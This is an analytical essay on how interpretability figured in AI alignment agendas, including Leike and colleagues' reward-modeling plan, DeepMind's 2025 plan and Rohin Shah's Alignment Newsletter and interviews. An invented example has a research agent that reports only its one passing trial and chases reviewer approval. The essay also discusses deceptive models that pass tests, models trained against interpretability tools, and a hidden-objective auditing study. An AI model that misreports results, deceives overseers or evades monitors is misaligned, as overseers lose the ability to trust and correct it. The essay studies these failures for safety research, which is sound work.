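The remaining mentions concern the training method. Leike and colleagues list ways a trained agent could help the user evaluate its successor, including "interpreting agent $A_k$'s internals", summarizing data and solving smaller problems the user delegates. They don't elaborate on the interpretation task. In the same passage, they say that people can't evaluate a neural network's internal activations unaided. So they expect users to need trained helpers to interpret a network well, which makes interpretability one of the tasks that recursive reward modeling is supposed to solve. Users would have to train such a helper without being able to check its interpretations directly.

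Leike and colleagues also claim that the reward model should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy, if judging is easier than doing. This matters to the whole design because people who understand the reward model know what the agent is "trying" to accomplish, even when they can't follow how it does so. For example, a chess program's aim of winning is much simpler than its play.

But even if people can evaluate outcomes easily, it doesn't follow that a network imitating their evaluations is easy to understand. Most people can tell at a glance whether a face looks friendly, but would struggle to explain how. The reward model in the Atari work was a convolutional network, as hard to interpret as other image networks of its time, and a reward model for novels or research papers would have to represent far more than one for *Breakout*. However, a reward model doesn't plan or act, so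 there may be less to understand, and researchers can test any interpretation of it by checking its outputs in different situations.

Understanding the reward model would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because of the reward-result gap in the table. Leike and colleagues define this gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function someone would infer from the agent's behavior. Poor exploration can cause such a gap. People who read the reward model correctly would then learn what the agent was trained to pursue, which may not be what its behavior serves.

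The third way interpretability enters the agenda is through a reward model that describes in ordinary language what it represents. Leike and colleagues expect words to work better than pictures for abstract concepts, though a reward model's representations won't match short phrases by default.

Leike and colleagues also describe an alternative to recursive reward modeling, their own method. In imitating expert reasoning, a model learns to answer a question by breaking it down as an expert would. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, it asks how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combines the answers. Since the model copies the steps as well as the result, they say this approach aims for better interpretability and more trust than recursive reward modeling, but they object that it may not be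 economically competitive. In recursive reward modeling, users can give feedback on how the agent reasoned, but the method doesn't require it, and they concede that such feedback could be hard to give if the policy isn't very interpretable.

### An illustration with a research agent

Leike and colleagues use the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, while another agent reviews the paper for the user. The details here are invented to show what looking at the internals would add.

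Suppose $A_2$ runs a robotic laboratory and writes in a paper that an additive makes cement stronger. The user is an engineer with no time to go through the raw data. $A_1$, which learned to review papers from this user's ratings, reads the draft and the laboratory's log.

$A_1$ finds that $A_2$ tried 20 additives and reported only the one that passed a statistical test. The test has a 5% chance of passing a useless additive. If all 20 were useless, the chance that at least one would pass is

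$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The engineer learns this from the review and gives the paper a low rating, and $A_2$'s next paper reports all the trials. A complete record of $A_2$'s actions was enough to catch the problem without looking inside $A_2$. The same goes for arithmetic errors, invented measurements, and claims that the data don't support.

Suppose one possible version of $A_2$ picks experiments for what they will reveal about cement, and another picks whatever reviewers such as $A_1$ have approved of before. Throughout training, both run the same experiments and write the same papers, so a reward model that scores papers and logs rewards them equally, and training has no basis for choosing between them. They behave differently only when the reviewer has a blind spot. If $A_1$ never asks how the cement holds up after a hard winter, the version that aims at approval may never test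 it.

With access to $A_2$'s internals, $A_1$ might be able to report that $A_2$'s choice of experiment depends heavily on a representation of what the reviewer checks, and hardly at all on the properties of cement. The engineer could then rate the reasoning as well as the paper. However, she can't check this report herself, so to make $A_1$ reliable, developers would need practice cases with known answers, such as networks in which they had deliberately planted this kind of dependence. There is also a risk that, if every such finding lowers $A_2$'s reward, training will produce a version of $A_2$ that still aims at approval but whose internals $A_1$ no longer interprets correctly.

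Leike and colleagues' plan does not depend on interpretability. In arguing that reward modeling could work in principle, they never mention a network's internals. If there is any set $H$ of histories in which an agent behaves as intended, a reward function that gives reward only for histories in $H$ makes the optimal policy behave as intended. In practice the reward model has to learn that function, and the Atari agents show that it can, at least in some games, with annotators who see only outcomes.

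The cement example raises the objection that two agents can share a history and still differ in what they do next. Leike and colleagues would answer with more testing, including adversarial tests that look for reviewers' blind spots, and with a modest standard of success. They ask only for enough trust to say with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones, which is too little for anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee. Under this standard, interpretability supports trust and is an optional source of better feedback.

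### Where DeepMind's safety team filed it

On September 27, 2018, weeks before the reward-modeling agenda came out, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a blog by DeepMind's safety researchers. Vika is Victoria Krakovna, a member of the team. The blog's first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Maini also co-wrote the reward-modeling agenda.

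Specification means ensuring that a system does what its operator really wants. Robustness means that the system stays within safe limits despite unexpected events, such as an attack or a change in its surroundings. Assurance means that people can understand and control the system while it is running. Ortega and Maini split assurance into monitoring, which includes interpretability, and enforcement, which includes the ability to interrupt the system.

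In Ortega and Maini's scheme, reward modeling belongs under specification, since it aims to get the agent's objective right. The reward-result gap is partly a robustness problem, and the agenda's section on trust corresponds to assurance, so both documents put interpretability in the same place. They differ a little on when people would use it. Ortega and Maini treat it as a way to watch a system in operation, while the agenda's safety certificates are evidence that a developer collects before asking others to trust the system. Leike and colleagues also leave enforcement out of their section on trust, so it doesn't explain how to stop an agent if an interpretability tool showed that it had gone wrong.

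CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, also used the three categories in a series of briefs explaining AI safety to policymakers. A reader who learned the field from these categories would have encountered interpretability as a way to check on AI systems, separate from the problem of giving them the right goals.

### DeepMind's approach in 2025

Seven years later DeepMind published a much longer plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). Its first author, Rohin Shah, wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, and Everitt and Shane Legg co-wrote both this plan and the 2018 agenda. The plan describes two lines of defense against an AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The developer first tries to train a model that has the right goals. In case that fails, the developer treats the model like a potentially disloyal employee,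 limiting its access and monitoring it constantly.

The later paper's central training technique, amplified oversight, grew out of the same idea as recursive reward modeling, that AI systems can help people judge outputs that are too hard to judge alone. Interpretability is one of three "enablers", research areas that could strengthen the other defenses. The other two are uncertainty estimates, which were among the ten approaches in the 2018 agenda, and safer design patterns, which resemble the design choices from that agenda's section on trust. Interpretability is still outside the main sequence of steps, but it is now grouped with work that the 2018 agenda counted as part of the method. It also takes up about ten pages of a main text of roughly ninety, compared with a paragraph in the 2018 agenda.

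The largest change is in the reasons for doing interpretability. Shah and colleagues name a failure that the agenda did not: a deceptive model that behaves well in order to pass its developer's tests. In theory, the algorithm inside such a model should differ from the one inside an honest model, so a close enough examination might detect the deception. They call this use alignment evaluation, and imagine an exhaustive analysis as the last step before a developer releases a very capable system.

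They list five further uses. Developers could check whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer, find the cause of a failure, or monitor a running system. Testers could look for inputs that make a model misbehave. In amplified oversight, each of two debating AIs could use interpretability tools to show that its opponent is lying or misleading the judge. This last use develops the idea of a helper that interprets $A_k$'s internals.

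Some uses of interpretability need better tools than others. A rough technique is enough for finding the cause of a failure, because it only has to suggest an idea that engineers can test. Shah and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues in which people found inputs that fooled a model in up to 35% less time when the words that most affected it were highlighted. A decision to release a system needs much firmer evidence, and Shah and colleagues judge that interpretability is "very far" from providing it.

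By this time the safety certificate had become the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. One kind would require understanding the model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. Shah and colleagues say such a case is still far from possible. For the models of early 2025, they relied on showing that a system is too weak to cause severe harm. For stronger models, they proposed showing that people would notice and stop any harmful output. Neither argument needs interpretability, though it could help with monitoring.

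Two tests they report explain some of this caution. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps of image classifiers by scrambling the weights in some layers of the network. Several kinds of map looked much the same afterwards, so those maps can't show what the scrambled layers had learned. Greydanus's method of blurring parts of the screen works differently, so this result doesn't count directly against it, but it does show that a convincing picture can mislead.

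The other test, published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues, came closer to an alignment evaluation. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then audited the model with interpretability tools, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. Several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on the training data, and the team without access to it failed. The result is encouraging for auditing, but it gives less support to the hope that examining a network's internals will be enough.

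The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues also excludes from its scope an option the 2018 agenda had left open, training models to be easier to understand, because inherently interpretable models seem hard to scale and would probably perform worse. It does recommend, as a design pattern, that developers keep models reasoning in readable text where they can.

The 2025 plan also warns that developers who train a model against an interpretability tool can no longer rely on that tool as evidence of safety, which is the problem in the cement example. The 2018 agenda mentions both a helper that reads the agent's internals during training and interpretability evidence in a certificate, but doesn't discuss whether one use could undermine the other. A developer who wants both would have to keep some tools out of training, just as the body that issues certificates would keep its test suite secret.

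## How did the Alignment Newsletter sort and judge interpretability papers?

The *Alignment Newsletter* contains many small judgments about interpretability, rather than the single one found in a survey or an agenda, because every week Shah had to decide which papers to include, where to file them and what to say about them. He treated interpretability as part of technical alignment research, and he opened an issue in March 2019 with an interpretability paper. He praised the paper for revealing something real about a neural network, but didn't connect it to any particular danger from AGI. Other opinions he published suggest that he was unsure whether people would need a deep understanding of advanced systems to keep them safe.

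### From spreadsheet to weekly email

In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah described his work as maintaining a giant spreadsheet and emailing subscribers a weekly list of changes to it. Before the first public issue, he had built a private version of the spreadsheet and a script that turned its rows into an email. Each row gives a paper or post's category, title, authors, venue and year, the newsletter issue that covered it, who summarized it, the summary and the opinion. One column marks the highlights, which went at the top of the issue.

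One issue from the spring of 2018 has 14 entries. Its only highlight is a paper on Reptile, a method for training networks that can learn to recognize new kinds of object from a few examples. The rest of the issue is divided into technical AI alignment, AI strategy and policy, AI capabilities, and news. Shah split the technical section into smaller categories, such as "learning human intent", which covers how a machine can find out what people want. Some entries have a summary and an opinion, and others have only a title.

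Shah's summaries grew longer over time, and he meant some of them to replace reading the paper. Readers who relied on these summaries would have known interpretability papers mainly through his account.

Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature of the newsletter. He argued that people write papers about ideas they already believe in, so a researcher who didn't do the work can help others see how much a result matters. But he had decided at the start to avoid strong critiques of individual research. He took sharper disagreements to the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment researchers), to private conversations, or to the version of the newsletter that circulated inside CHAI. So a friendly opinion in the public newsletter is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, and the lack of an objection is little evidence that he agreed.

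Some of the opinions were by contributors other than Shah. Richard Ngo began contributing summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. From then on, issues used labels such as "Rohin's opinion" and "Richard's opinion". CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that the newsletter had eight active summarizers by that September, who could choose to be paid, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. More than 2,600 people subscribed by May 2022, according to Shah's page on the Effective Altruism Forum. The issues stopped in July 2022 with number 173, the last in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version that Robert Miles recorded.

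### Where interpretability belonged

The Alignment Newsletter gave interpretability its own heading under technical alignment and put fairness and bias under near-term concerns. This places interpretability closer to AGI safety than one might guess from Shah's retrospective. One of his guesses there about who subscribed was that many technical researchers care about "AI ethics, fairness, bias, explanations and so on", topics he covered only occasionally. He added that people interested in the short-term effects of AI may also be more likely to take an interest in the long-term ones.

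The two classifications may be compatible. "Explanations" could mean accounts of single decisions for the people they affect, such as the doctor in the Berkeley group's X-ray example. Shah's highlights included research on what a network has learned in general, which has less to do with anyone's right to an explanation.

Shah also filed some closely related work outside "Interpretability", including some of the entries that bear most directly on safety. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail, had their own category. So did agent foundations, where Shah put at least one post on how to tell from a program's internals whether it is pursuing a goal. Verification came up in several places. An issue from spring 2018 lists a one-day meeting on machine learning and formal methods under news, and Shah called it an unusually good venue.

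### How much room it got

Interpretability supplied a highlight in one of the three issues examined here, which date from spring 2018, July 2018 and March 2019. In the spring issue, 6 of the 14 entries are on technical alignment, and none of those is about interpretability. The July issue has two highlights, a Dota-playing system from OpenAI and a set of questions and answers on Paul Christiano's research agenda. The March issue lists an interpretability paper first, ahead of a paper on making image classifiers robust. The newsletter had reached 79 issues by the turn of the year 2020, so these three show that interpretability was sometimes a highlight but are too few to establish how often.

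Shah began to give issues descriptive titles with number 54, in the spring of 2019, and none of the 26 titles from 54 to 79 mentions interpretability. Four mention robustness and a fifth mentions adversarial examples. Two more are about mesa optimization or inner alignment, the problem that training may produce a model with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The title of number 79 describes recursive reward modeling, the training method in the DeepMind agenda, as "an alignment technique integrated with deep RL", but no title mentions the agenda's section on trust. However, a title has room for only one or two highlights, and the March 2019 issue came out a few weeks before the descriptive titles began.

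Adversarial examples received a lot of attention in this period, with 12 highlights in the spreadsheet, all from 2018 and 2019. Seven come from a single issue, in which Shah separately summarized a paper and six published responses to it. Counting that exchange as one item would reduce the total to six. Hendrycks, who had joined specifically to cover robustness, wrote two of the 12 summaries. The retrospective mentions no contributor who had taken on interpretability in the same way.

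Agent foundations provides a better test of whether counts reflect priority. Of 25 ordinary entries in that category from issues 16 to 63, 12 have no summary. Shah had said this was because he often found the work hard to understand. He wrote that one result, on two agents who must coordinate on the same choice, was cool, but that he didn't want to speculate on its relevance to alignment because this was not his area. The missing summaries therefore reflect the limits of his knowledge, not a judgment that the topic was unimportant.

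What Shah saw also depended on his sources, which were other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site that recommends new preprints and had been his main source of academic work. By April 2019 he found that Arxiv Sanity was "basically not working any more", and that Twitter was showing him more and more attention-grabbing posts. Meanwhile, the Alignment Forum was publishing much more that he wanted to cover. Of the 25 entries on agent foundations, 23 are posts on that forum or its sister site LessWrong. Interpretability researchers mostly published in academic venues or in *Distill*, an online journal, so Shah was likely to miss some of their work as his academic sources failed.

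Shah told a commenter that he could decide in about five minutes whether to include something, and that most of his time went into reading and summarizing. A long paper in an unfamiliar technical area therefore took him a long time to cover, even when he thought it worth including.

Interpretability became more visible in later issue titles. Issue 111 is about hypotheses on the "circuits" inside networks, issue 116 is about explaining what neurons detect, and issue 147, from 2021, gives an overview of the interpretability landscape. Shah based that overview on a post that summarized 70 papers. The field had grown by then, which may be enough to explain the change, but the existing summaries probably also helped.

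### Activation atlases

The March 2019 issue opened with an interpretability paper, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Shan Carter and colleagues. Shah wrote both the summary and the opinion. He started with earlier work by the same circle of researchers, which "names" each neuron after the input that activates it most. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) had explored the displays researchers can make by combining such techniques. That article came out before the newsletter began, so Shah had no summary of it to link to and described the approach in a few lines. Once neurons have meanings, such as "tennis ball", a researcher can work out which neurons led the network to its answer for a given picture.

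This explains one picture at a time. Carter's group wanted to see how neurons act together across many pictures. They studied InceptionV1, which won the classification task in a well-known image recognition contest in 2014. They made an atlas of one layer in five steps.

1. They took a million images, picked a random patch of each (away from the border), and recorded the activations of the layer at that patch. This produced a million lists of numbers.
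2. They used a technique of the same kind as t-SNE to give each list a place on a flat page.
3. They divided the page into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell.
4. They used feature visualization to turn each average into an image, and put the image in its cell.
5. They worked out which class, such as "fireboat", each cell most supports.

If a cell contains $n$ lists $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the average is

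$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

A 50 by 50 grid has 2,500 cells, so each represents about 400 patches on average, though cells in crowded parts of the page represent many more than cells in sparse parts.

The fifth step uses attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributes to a class's score. A simple version multiplies each activation by the amount the score would change if that activation went up by one, then adds the results. Suppose a layer has only two units, and a cell's average activation is 3 for the water unit and 1 for the brick unit. If the fireboat score rises by 0.5 per unit of water and falls by 0.2 per unit of brick, the cell contributes $3 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 1.3$ to "fireboat". If the streetcar score falls by 0.4 per unit of water and rises by 0.6 per unit of brick, the cell contributes $-0.6$ to "streetcar", so it supports "fireboat".

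The real atlas shows something similar. InceptionV1 uses windows and, to a lesser extent, crane-like structures to recognize both fireboats and streetcars. It tells them apart partly by water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars. Some paths across the atlas also follow ideas that people recognize, such as from open water to beaches to rocky cliffs. Concepts are more specific in later layers, where, for example, sand and water combine into a sandbar.

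The most striking result came from comparing grey whales with great white sharks. For the shark, the network responds to the teeth and mouth, and one of the images in that part of the atlas looks like a baseball. Carter's group pasted a patch of a baseball into the top left corner of a picture of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried several such examples and found them quite effective.

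Shah thought this result showed clearly "that we are learning something real about the network". The researchers used the atlas to predict that an odd change to an image would fool the network, then tested the prediction. A false but plausible explanation would probably have failed the test. Many of the maps and pictures from the same period do not meet this standard.

Shah disagreed slightly with Carter's group about why atlases work. They presented the method as a way to understand how neurons interact, while he thought the key was that an atlas uses only images like those the network normally sees. Nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is meaningless static, and explaining the whole network means accounting for its behavior on static too, which nobody can interpret. An atlas leaves out such inputs, so it shows patterns people have a chance of understanding.

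This is a good argument for readable results, but it has a limitation for AGI safety. An atlas made from ordinary photographs shows what a network does with ordinary photographs, and leaves out the unusual inputs that matter to people who worry about a model behaving well in training and badly later. Shah didn't raise this point. He hoped researchers would next use interpretability to repair networks, though he noted that this would require ways for people to "tweak" a network by hand, which interpretability research doesn't usually include.

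OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* gives a more practical reason for the work. As people use AI systems in more sensitive settings, understanding better how the systems decide will let developers identify weaknesses and investigate failures. The baseball is a small example of such a weakness. Neither OpenAI's reason nor Shah's opinion depends on AGI, and both would also apply to a company that sells image classifiers.

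### Related work under other headings

Some of Shah's opinions on neighboring topics have consequences for interpretability. The seven entries on adversarial examples in one issue concern a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. An adversarial image can look unchanged to a person and still make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that this happens because the classifier relies on patterns that do predict the right answer but are fragile and mean nothing to people. Another possible explanation is that the classifier responds to a signal that is useless for the task.

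To test this, they took an image of, say, a dog and altered it slightly so that a network classified it as a cat. They then labeled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog to people, and did the same for a whole set of images. A new network trained on these apparently mislabeled images performed well on normal test images. If the alterations had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about cats from them.

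Shah accepted the explanation and wrote, in reply to a critic, that adversarial examples persist because models use different features from the ones people use. One of the published responses, by Justin Gilmer and Hendrycks, mentions that a model given only the very fine detail of each image, which looks like uniform gray to a person, can still classify more than half the images correctly.

If that is right, it creates a problem for methods like the activation atlas, because the penalty on static in feature visualization may also remove patterns that the network uses. The baseball example shows that recognizable features influence the network's answers, but not that they account for all of them. Shah reviewed the two papers a few months apart and didn't discuss this connection.

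In issue 68, a contributor who signed as Cody summarized later work by the same group on networks trained to resist small changes to their input. The researchers asked whether such networks represent images more as people do. They changed one image until its activations in the second-to-last layer matched those of another. If the network represents images much as people do, the two images should also look alike to a person. The work suggests another way to make networks interpretable, which is to train them so that their features make sense to people from the start. The newsletter filed the summary under adversarial examples.

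The entry that comes closest to naming a danger covers a post by Daniel Filan, listed under agent foundations in issue 22. Filan asked how to tell from a program's code, without running it, whether the program is an optimizer, meaning roughly that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Under one definition, something is an optimizer if its objective reaches a higher value than it would if that thing didn't exist. Filan objected that a bottle cap would then be an optimizer for keeping water in the bottle. Even if one rules out bottle caps because they have a simpler description, a liver would still seem to optimize its owner's bank balance, which wouldn't grow if the owner had no liver.

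Shah explained why the definition matters. People worry that a deployed AI will optimize some measure by doing something unexpected and unwelcome. He therefore wanted to be able to tell from a system's internals whether treating it as an agent with a particular goal would predict its behavior, especially in new situations. This is a use for interpretability, though Shah did not call it that, and it addresses a specific failure by inspecting the system before deployment. None of the techniques from 2018 could answer his question for a large network. The activation atlas, a year later, showed which features led to a classification but revealed nothing about goals.

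The same issue has an entry on a paper by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who tried to answer a related question from behavior alone. They modeled a moving object in a simple grid world in two ways, as an agent heading for a goal and as a device that only reacts to the type of square it is facing and to its own previous action, and then calculated which model fitted its movements better. With equal initial odds for the two models, the comparison reduces to

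$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior})}{P(\text{device} \mid \text{behavior})} = \frac{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{device})}$$

The method picked the intuitive answer in the constructed examples. But it can use only observed behavior, and Filan's question was about a system that nobody has run yet.

Shah was harder on another paper Everitt co-wrote, *Understanding Agent Incentives with Causal Influence Diagrams*. It represents an agent's decision as a diagram of causes and effects, and gives criteria for deriving from the diagram which facts the agent would want to know and which it would want to change. Shah called the criteria "theoretically quite nice" but asked how they fitted into the broader picture. He considered possible answers, such as extracting such a diagram from an AI system, or just understanding incentives better in the expectation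 that more knowledge would somehow help, but found none of them very compelling.

This entry appeared in the same issue as the one on activation atlases. Shah could have asked the same question there, since "more knowledge will help somehow" also fairly describes his case for the atlas. One difference is that the atlas came with a demonstration on a real network. Shah seems to have given credit for evidence that a method works, and to have asked for a safety argument when that evidence was missing. That would be a sensible way to judge individual papers, but it leaves the purpose of interpretability unstated.

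### Whether safety requires deep understanding

A newsletter has no plan that could fail without interpretability. Shah's opinions on other people's plans do show what he thought a plan would need. In the July 2018 issue he discussed a post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, on why alignment might need mathematicians. A scientist, Garrabrant suggested, is good at telling 50% from 99.99%, while a mathematician is good at telling 99.99% from 100%. The last step seems unimportant until a powerful search is involved. A single draw from a normal distribution has about a 0.003% chance of landing more than four standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one of a million draws does so is

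$$1 - (1 - 0.00003)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1$$

Similarly, an AI that searches through a million plans may find the one that exploits a very rare flaw. People would then need to understand the system deeply, because a low failure rate in tests would not be enough.

Shah accepted this for an AI vastly smarter than people. But he pointed out that people keep one another in check fairly well "without a deep understanding of what makes humans tick", and suggested that perhaps they could do the same with AI systems that become more capable step by step. He said he was pretty confused on the point. If his suggestion is right, interpretability would be useful but not essential. Garrabrant's argument doesn't directly support interpretability either, since he had in mind a mathematical understanding, not one gained by inspecting trained networks.

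In the same issue, Shah commented on an argument that an AI must be able to prove a change to itself is safe before making it. He thought a bad change would usually make the AI perform worse without turning it against people, so the AI could notice the problem and undo the change. As evidence he cited OpenAI's Dota system, which learned to beat human players even though one version of the code had a serious bug. But in his summary of that system earlier in the issue, he had called the same fact "not encouraging for safety".

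The bug did not produce a disaster, which supports Shah's opinion. But the system still won its games, so anyone who judged it by the results might have missed the bug. Looking inside the system might have revealed it. Zahavy and colleagues had already used their maps this way on the Atari agent that depended on the score display.

Shah allowed for one exception. If part of the system were working against its developers, it might exploit such bugs, and testing after each change would not be a reliable safeguard. He expected this case to need its own research, but he didn't say whether that would involve looking inside the system.

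## What did the reviews of 2018 and 2019 say interpretability was for?

In July 2018 Shah left open whether researchers would have to look inside a system to catch a part of it that was working against them. Eighteen months later, in the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, he listed seven things researchers might do if they could look inside a system, but reported almost nothing about whether they were able to. His podcast interviews and a yearly comparison of AI safety charities covered interpretability even less, largely because of who was reviewing and who the reviews were for.

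### Seven uses

Shah said he had barely touched on interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy (showing that self-directed machines such as driverless cars will behave safely) because he had not followed those fields. Interpretability still has its own heading, directly after universality. In the short version of the review, the paragraph on universality ends with "It is also very related to…", and the heading "Interpretability" completes the sentence.

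Universality is the property that an overseer knows everything the system it oversees knows. The overseer in question was a huge imaginary team of people, each answering one small part of a question. A model could hardly trick a team that knew everything it knew, and Shah's first reason for wanting to look inside models was that people could then find out what a model knows. His full list of uses was:

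- finding out what a model knows;
- finding situations in which a model would stop being corrigible, that is, stop keeping people in control;
- spotting a process of optimization inside a model and learning how it came about;
- preventing deception from arising;
- getting more understandable models out of training;
- giving feedback on how a model reached a decision, as well as on the decision;
- learning about the world from a model that never acts in it.

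The last and least obvious use is to learn about the world by studying a model. For example, a chemist might train a model to predict which compounds are poisonous, then study it to learn what makes them poisonous. Nobody would have to build an agent to act on that knowledge.

Shah thought interpretability tools probably could not deal with a model that was already deceptive, since the model could work out how to fool them. He hoped preventing deception would be easier. DeepMind's 2025 plan, of which he was first author, is more hopeful on this point, since it includes searching a finished model for deception.

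He also mentioned interpretability earlier in the review, under worst-case guarantees. In one proposal, an adversary searches for inputs that would make an agent incorrigible, using interpretability tools to help it follow the agent's thinking. The forecasting section includes a related argument. Some critics of machine learning had complained that researchers work by trial and error and don't understand the systems they build. If the field concentrated on understanding, the argument goes, researchers would make more deliberate design choices and be more likely to build aligned systems.

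It is hard to tell how much of this Shah believed. He aimed to explain what other people had said in a way they would agree with, and to put his own opinions in italics. He also left out the names of authors and organizations so that readers would judge ideas on their merits. A newcomer could not tell from the text who gave which reason, or whether anybody was working on it. The list is therefore best read as reasons that alignment researchers were giving by the end of 2019.

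### One paper to start with

The interpretability passage is about 190 words, or 2% of the long version, and is mostly about the uses of interpretability. In the last sentence, Shah wrote that he hadn't kept up with the research and couldn't say how it had progressed, but that readers could start with activation atlases.

This was the paper with the baseball and the grey whale, which he had put at the top of a newsletter issue ten months earlier. It is a good introduction to the techniques but a poor match for the list. An image classifier doesn't deceive anyone, and keeping people in control of it isn't a concern. The atlas comes closest to the first use, since it shows some of the features a network has learned to recognize. The passage doesn't address the much harder question of whether similar methods could reveal what an agent knows about its overseer.

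Elsewhere in the review, Shah described specific work on topics he had followed. On impact regularization, which aims to build agents that avoid large side effects, he named two measures from 2018 and explained how researchers had since combined them in one framework. He also covered a new definition of impact and some doubts about whether the approach would work. On debate, he reported tests with images and question answering, and a theoretical result about questions too complex for a debate to settle correctly.

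Adversarial examples make a fairer comparison, because Shah had disclaimed them in the same sentence as interpretability. They still got about 300 words and three developments:

- Image classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns, as Ilyas's group had found.
- Training a network to resist one kind of alteration doesn't protect it against other kinds, so researchers had begun to test against several.
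- Researchers had started to use adversarial attacks to evaluate agents trained by reinforcement learning, which often never face a separate test and may only have memorized a single course of action.

The newsletter had covered adversarial examples in detail, so the disclaimer alone doesn't explain why the passage on interpretability reports no results. Shah had read less about interpretability.

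Shah's other rule for choosing articles doesn't explain it either. He favored work with some conceptual insight and left out papers whose main contribution was a better score on some measure. An interpretability paper such as the one on activation atlases would easily have qualified.

### The 2019 interview

Shah had already surveyed the field on a Future of Life Institute podcast in the spring of 2019. Interpretability was one of the episode's nine listed topics, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was one of its eight recommended readings. He had little to say about interpretability, but gave a different reason from the one in his written review, explaining that there was a great deal of technical research on the subject and not much of it took the perspective of AI alignment.

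The two reasons would lead a newcomer to different conclusions. If Shah had not kept up, relevant work might exist that he hadn't seen. If few people were doing interpretability for the sake of alignment, a new researcher could fill that gap.

Shah spent most of his time warning against training a system against the tools meant to check it, a warning that DeepMind's 2025 plan would later repeat. Developers can do this unintentionally if they repeatedly examine a system and fix what they find. He said he would be pretty pessimistic about a system in which the tools had found 10 or 20 errors.

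A little arithmetic shows why the number of errors matters. If a tool catches a share $p$ of all faults and has found $k$ of them, there were about $k/p$ to begin with, and the number it missed is about

$$k\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a tool catches 80% of faults, finding one suggests that a quarter of a fault remains on average, and finding 20 suggests that five remain. Developers can fix all 20 and get a clean result on the next examination, but if the tool misses the same kinds of fault every time, the other five are still there. A clean result looks the same whether developers fixed one fault or 20, so anyone relying on it needs to know how many rounds of examination and fixing came before it.

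The host, Lucas Perry, then suggested that the interpretability of neural networks was basically nowhere. Shah agreed. He mentioned saliency maps, feature visualization and models that make up an explanation after the fact, and said none of these seemed especially good, though some gave more insight than people had before. He said this within weeks of praising the activation atlas in the newsletter. The two judgments are compatible if the atlas was real progress from a very low starting point, but the interview alone would have left a more discouraging impression than the newsletter alone.

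Interpretability came up once more, in a discussion of Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's forecast that advanced AI will consist of many services, each with a limited task, instead of a single agent with long-term goals. Shah saw a safety advantage in this, because people could watch which services contact each other. If the service that runs a paperclip company contacted one for synthetic biology, somebody could investigate.

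Perry asked whether designers could build similar points of inspection into a single agent. Shah answered that, as far as he knew, they couldn't. Designers might know where in a network a certain kind of information should flow, but they couldn't work out from that information what the system was doing, because the network was "just not interpretable enough". In this argument, poor interpretability was a reason to prefer a different kind of system, which people could supervise without interpretability.

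### The 2020 interview with Buck Shlegeris

In April 2020 Shah returned to the podcast with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, to discuss the written review. The episode, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, lasts well over two hours. Its 22 timestamps include universality and impact regularization but not interpretability. Perry introduced the topic by asking to pick up the pace, and Shah covered it in fewer than 90 words.

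He said they had basically covered interpretability already, since universality is a specific kind of it. His case for interpretability was that if people understood what their AI systems were doing, they could notice when a system wasn't aligned "and fix that somehow". He called the case clear-cut but the chance of success pretty uncertain. He didn't repeat his warning from the year before about fixing a system again and again.

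Shah had spent the previous seven minutes on universality, a closely related idea, so this treatment was not dismissive. He said he might be more excited about universality than about research into whether people can split hard problems into small pieces, which he had just called one of the higher-value areas. His example resembled MIRI's story-writing AI that plagiarizes. An AI with access to a million books writes a novel by combining plot points and passages from five of them. A supervisor who doesn't know which five would have to read all million to be sure of catching the plagiarism. With universality, the supervisor would know what the AI had copied, and that it had done so to look original.

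Shlegeris cared about interpretability as a part of inner alignment (getting a trained model to pursue the intended goal), which he thought made up at least half of AI safety. An overseer with universality would know whether a model was behaving well only to win trust, which he said would resolve about half of his worries about safety.

The two then disagreed about which failures would remain. Shah pointed out that universality covers only what a model knows now. A model might be sincere today and become deceptive later, when a new opportunity gives it a reason, and the change could surprise the model itself. He compared this to teenagers who swear to love each other forever. Shlegeris was less worried. He would ask the model for its best arguments that it was misaligned, and he thought that if he could trust the answer, the remaining failures would be accidents. He added that developers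 could select a model for how well it predicts itself, whereas teenagers were never selected for the accuracy of their oaths.

Shlegeris also thought that a lack of access to models' internals would hold back other research. He objected that methods for limiting an agent's impact assume designers can access the agent's goals or its model of the world. He expected powerful systems to be trained with reinforcement learning and given a goal as an English sentence, and nobody would have access to the representations they used. He thought designers would have to solve universality, robustness and transparency before they could limit impact this way, and would then no longer need to. Shah agreed that the existing algorithms had this problem, but did not think every future version must have it.

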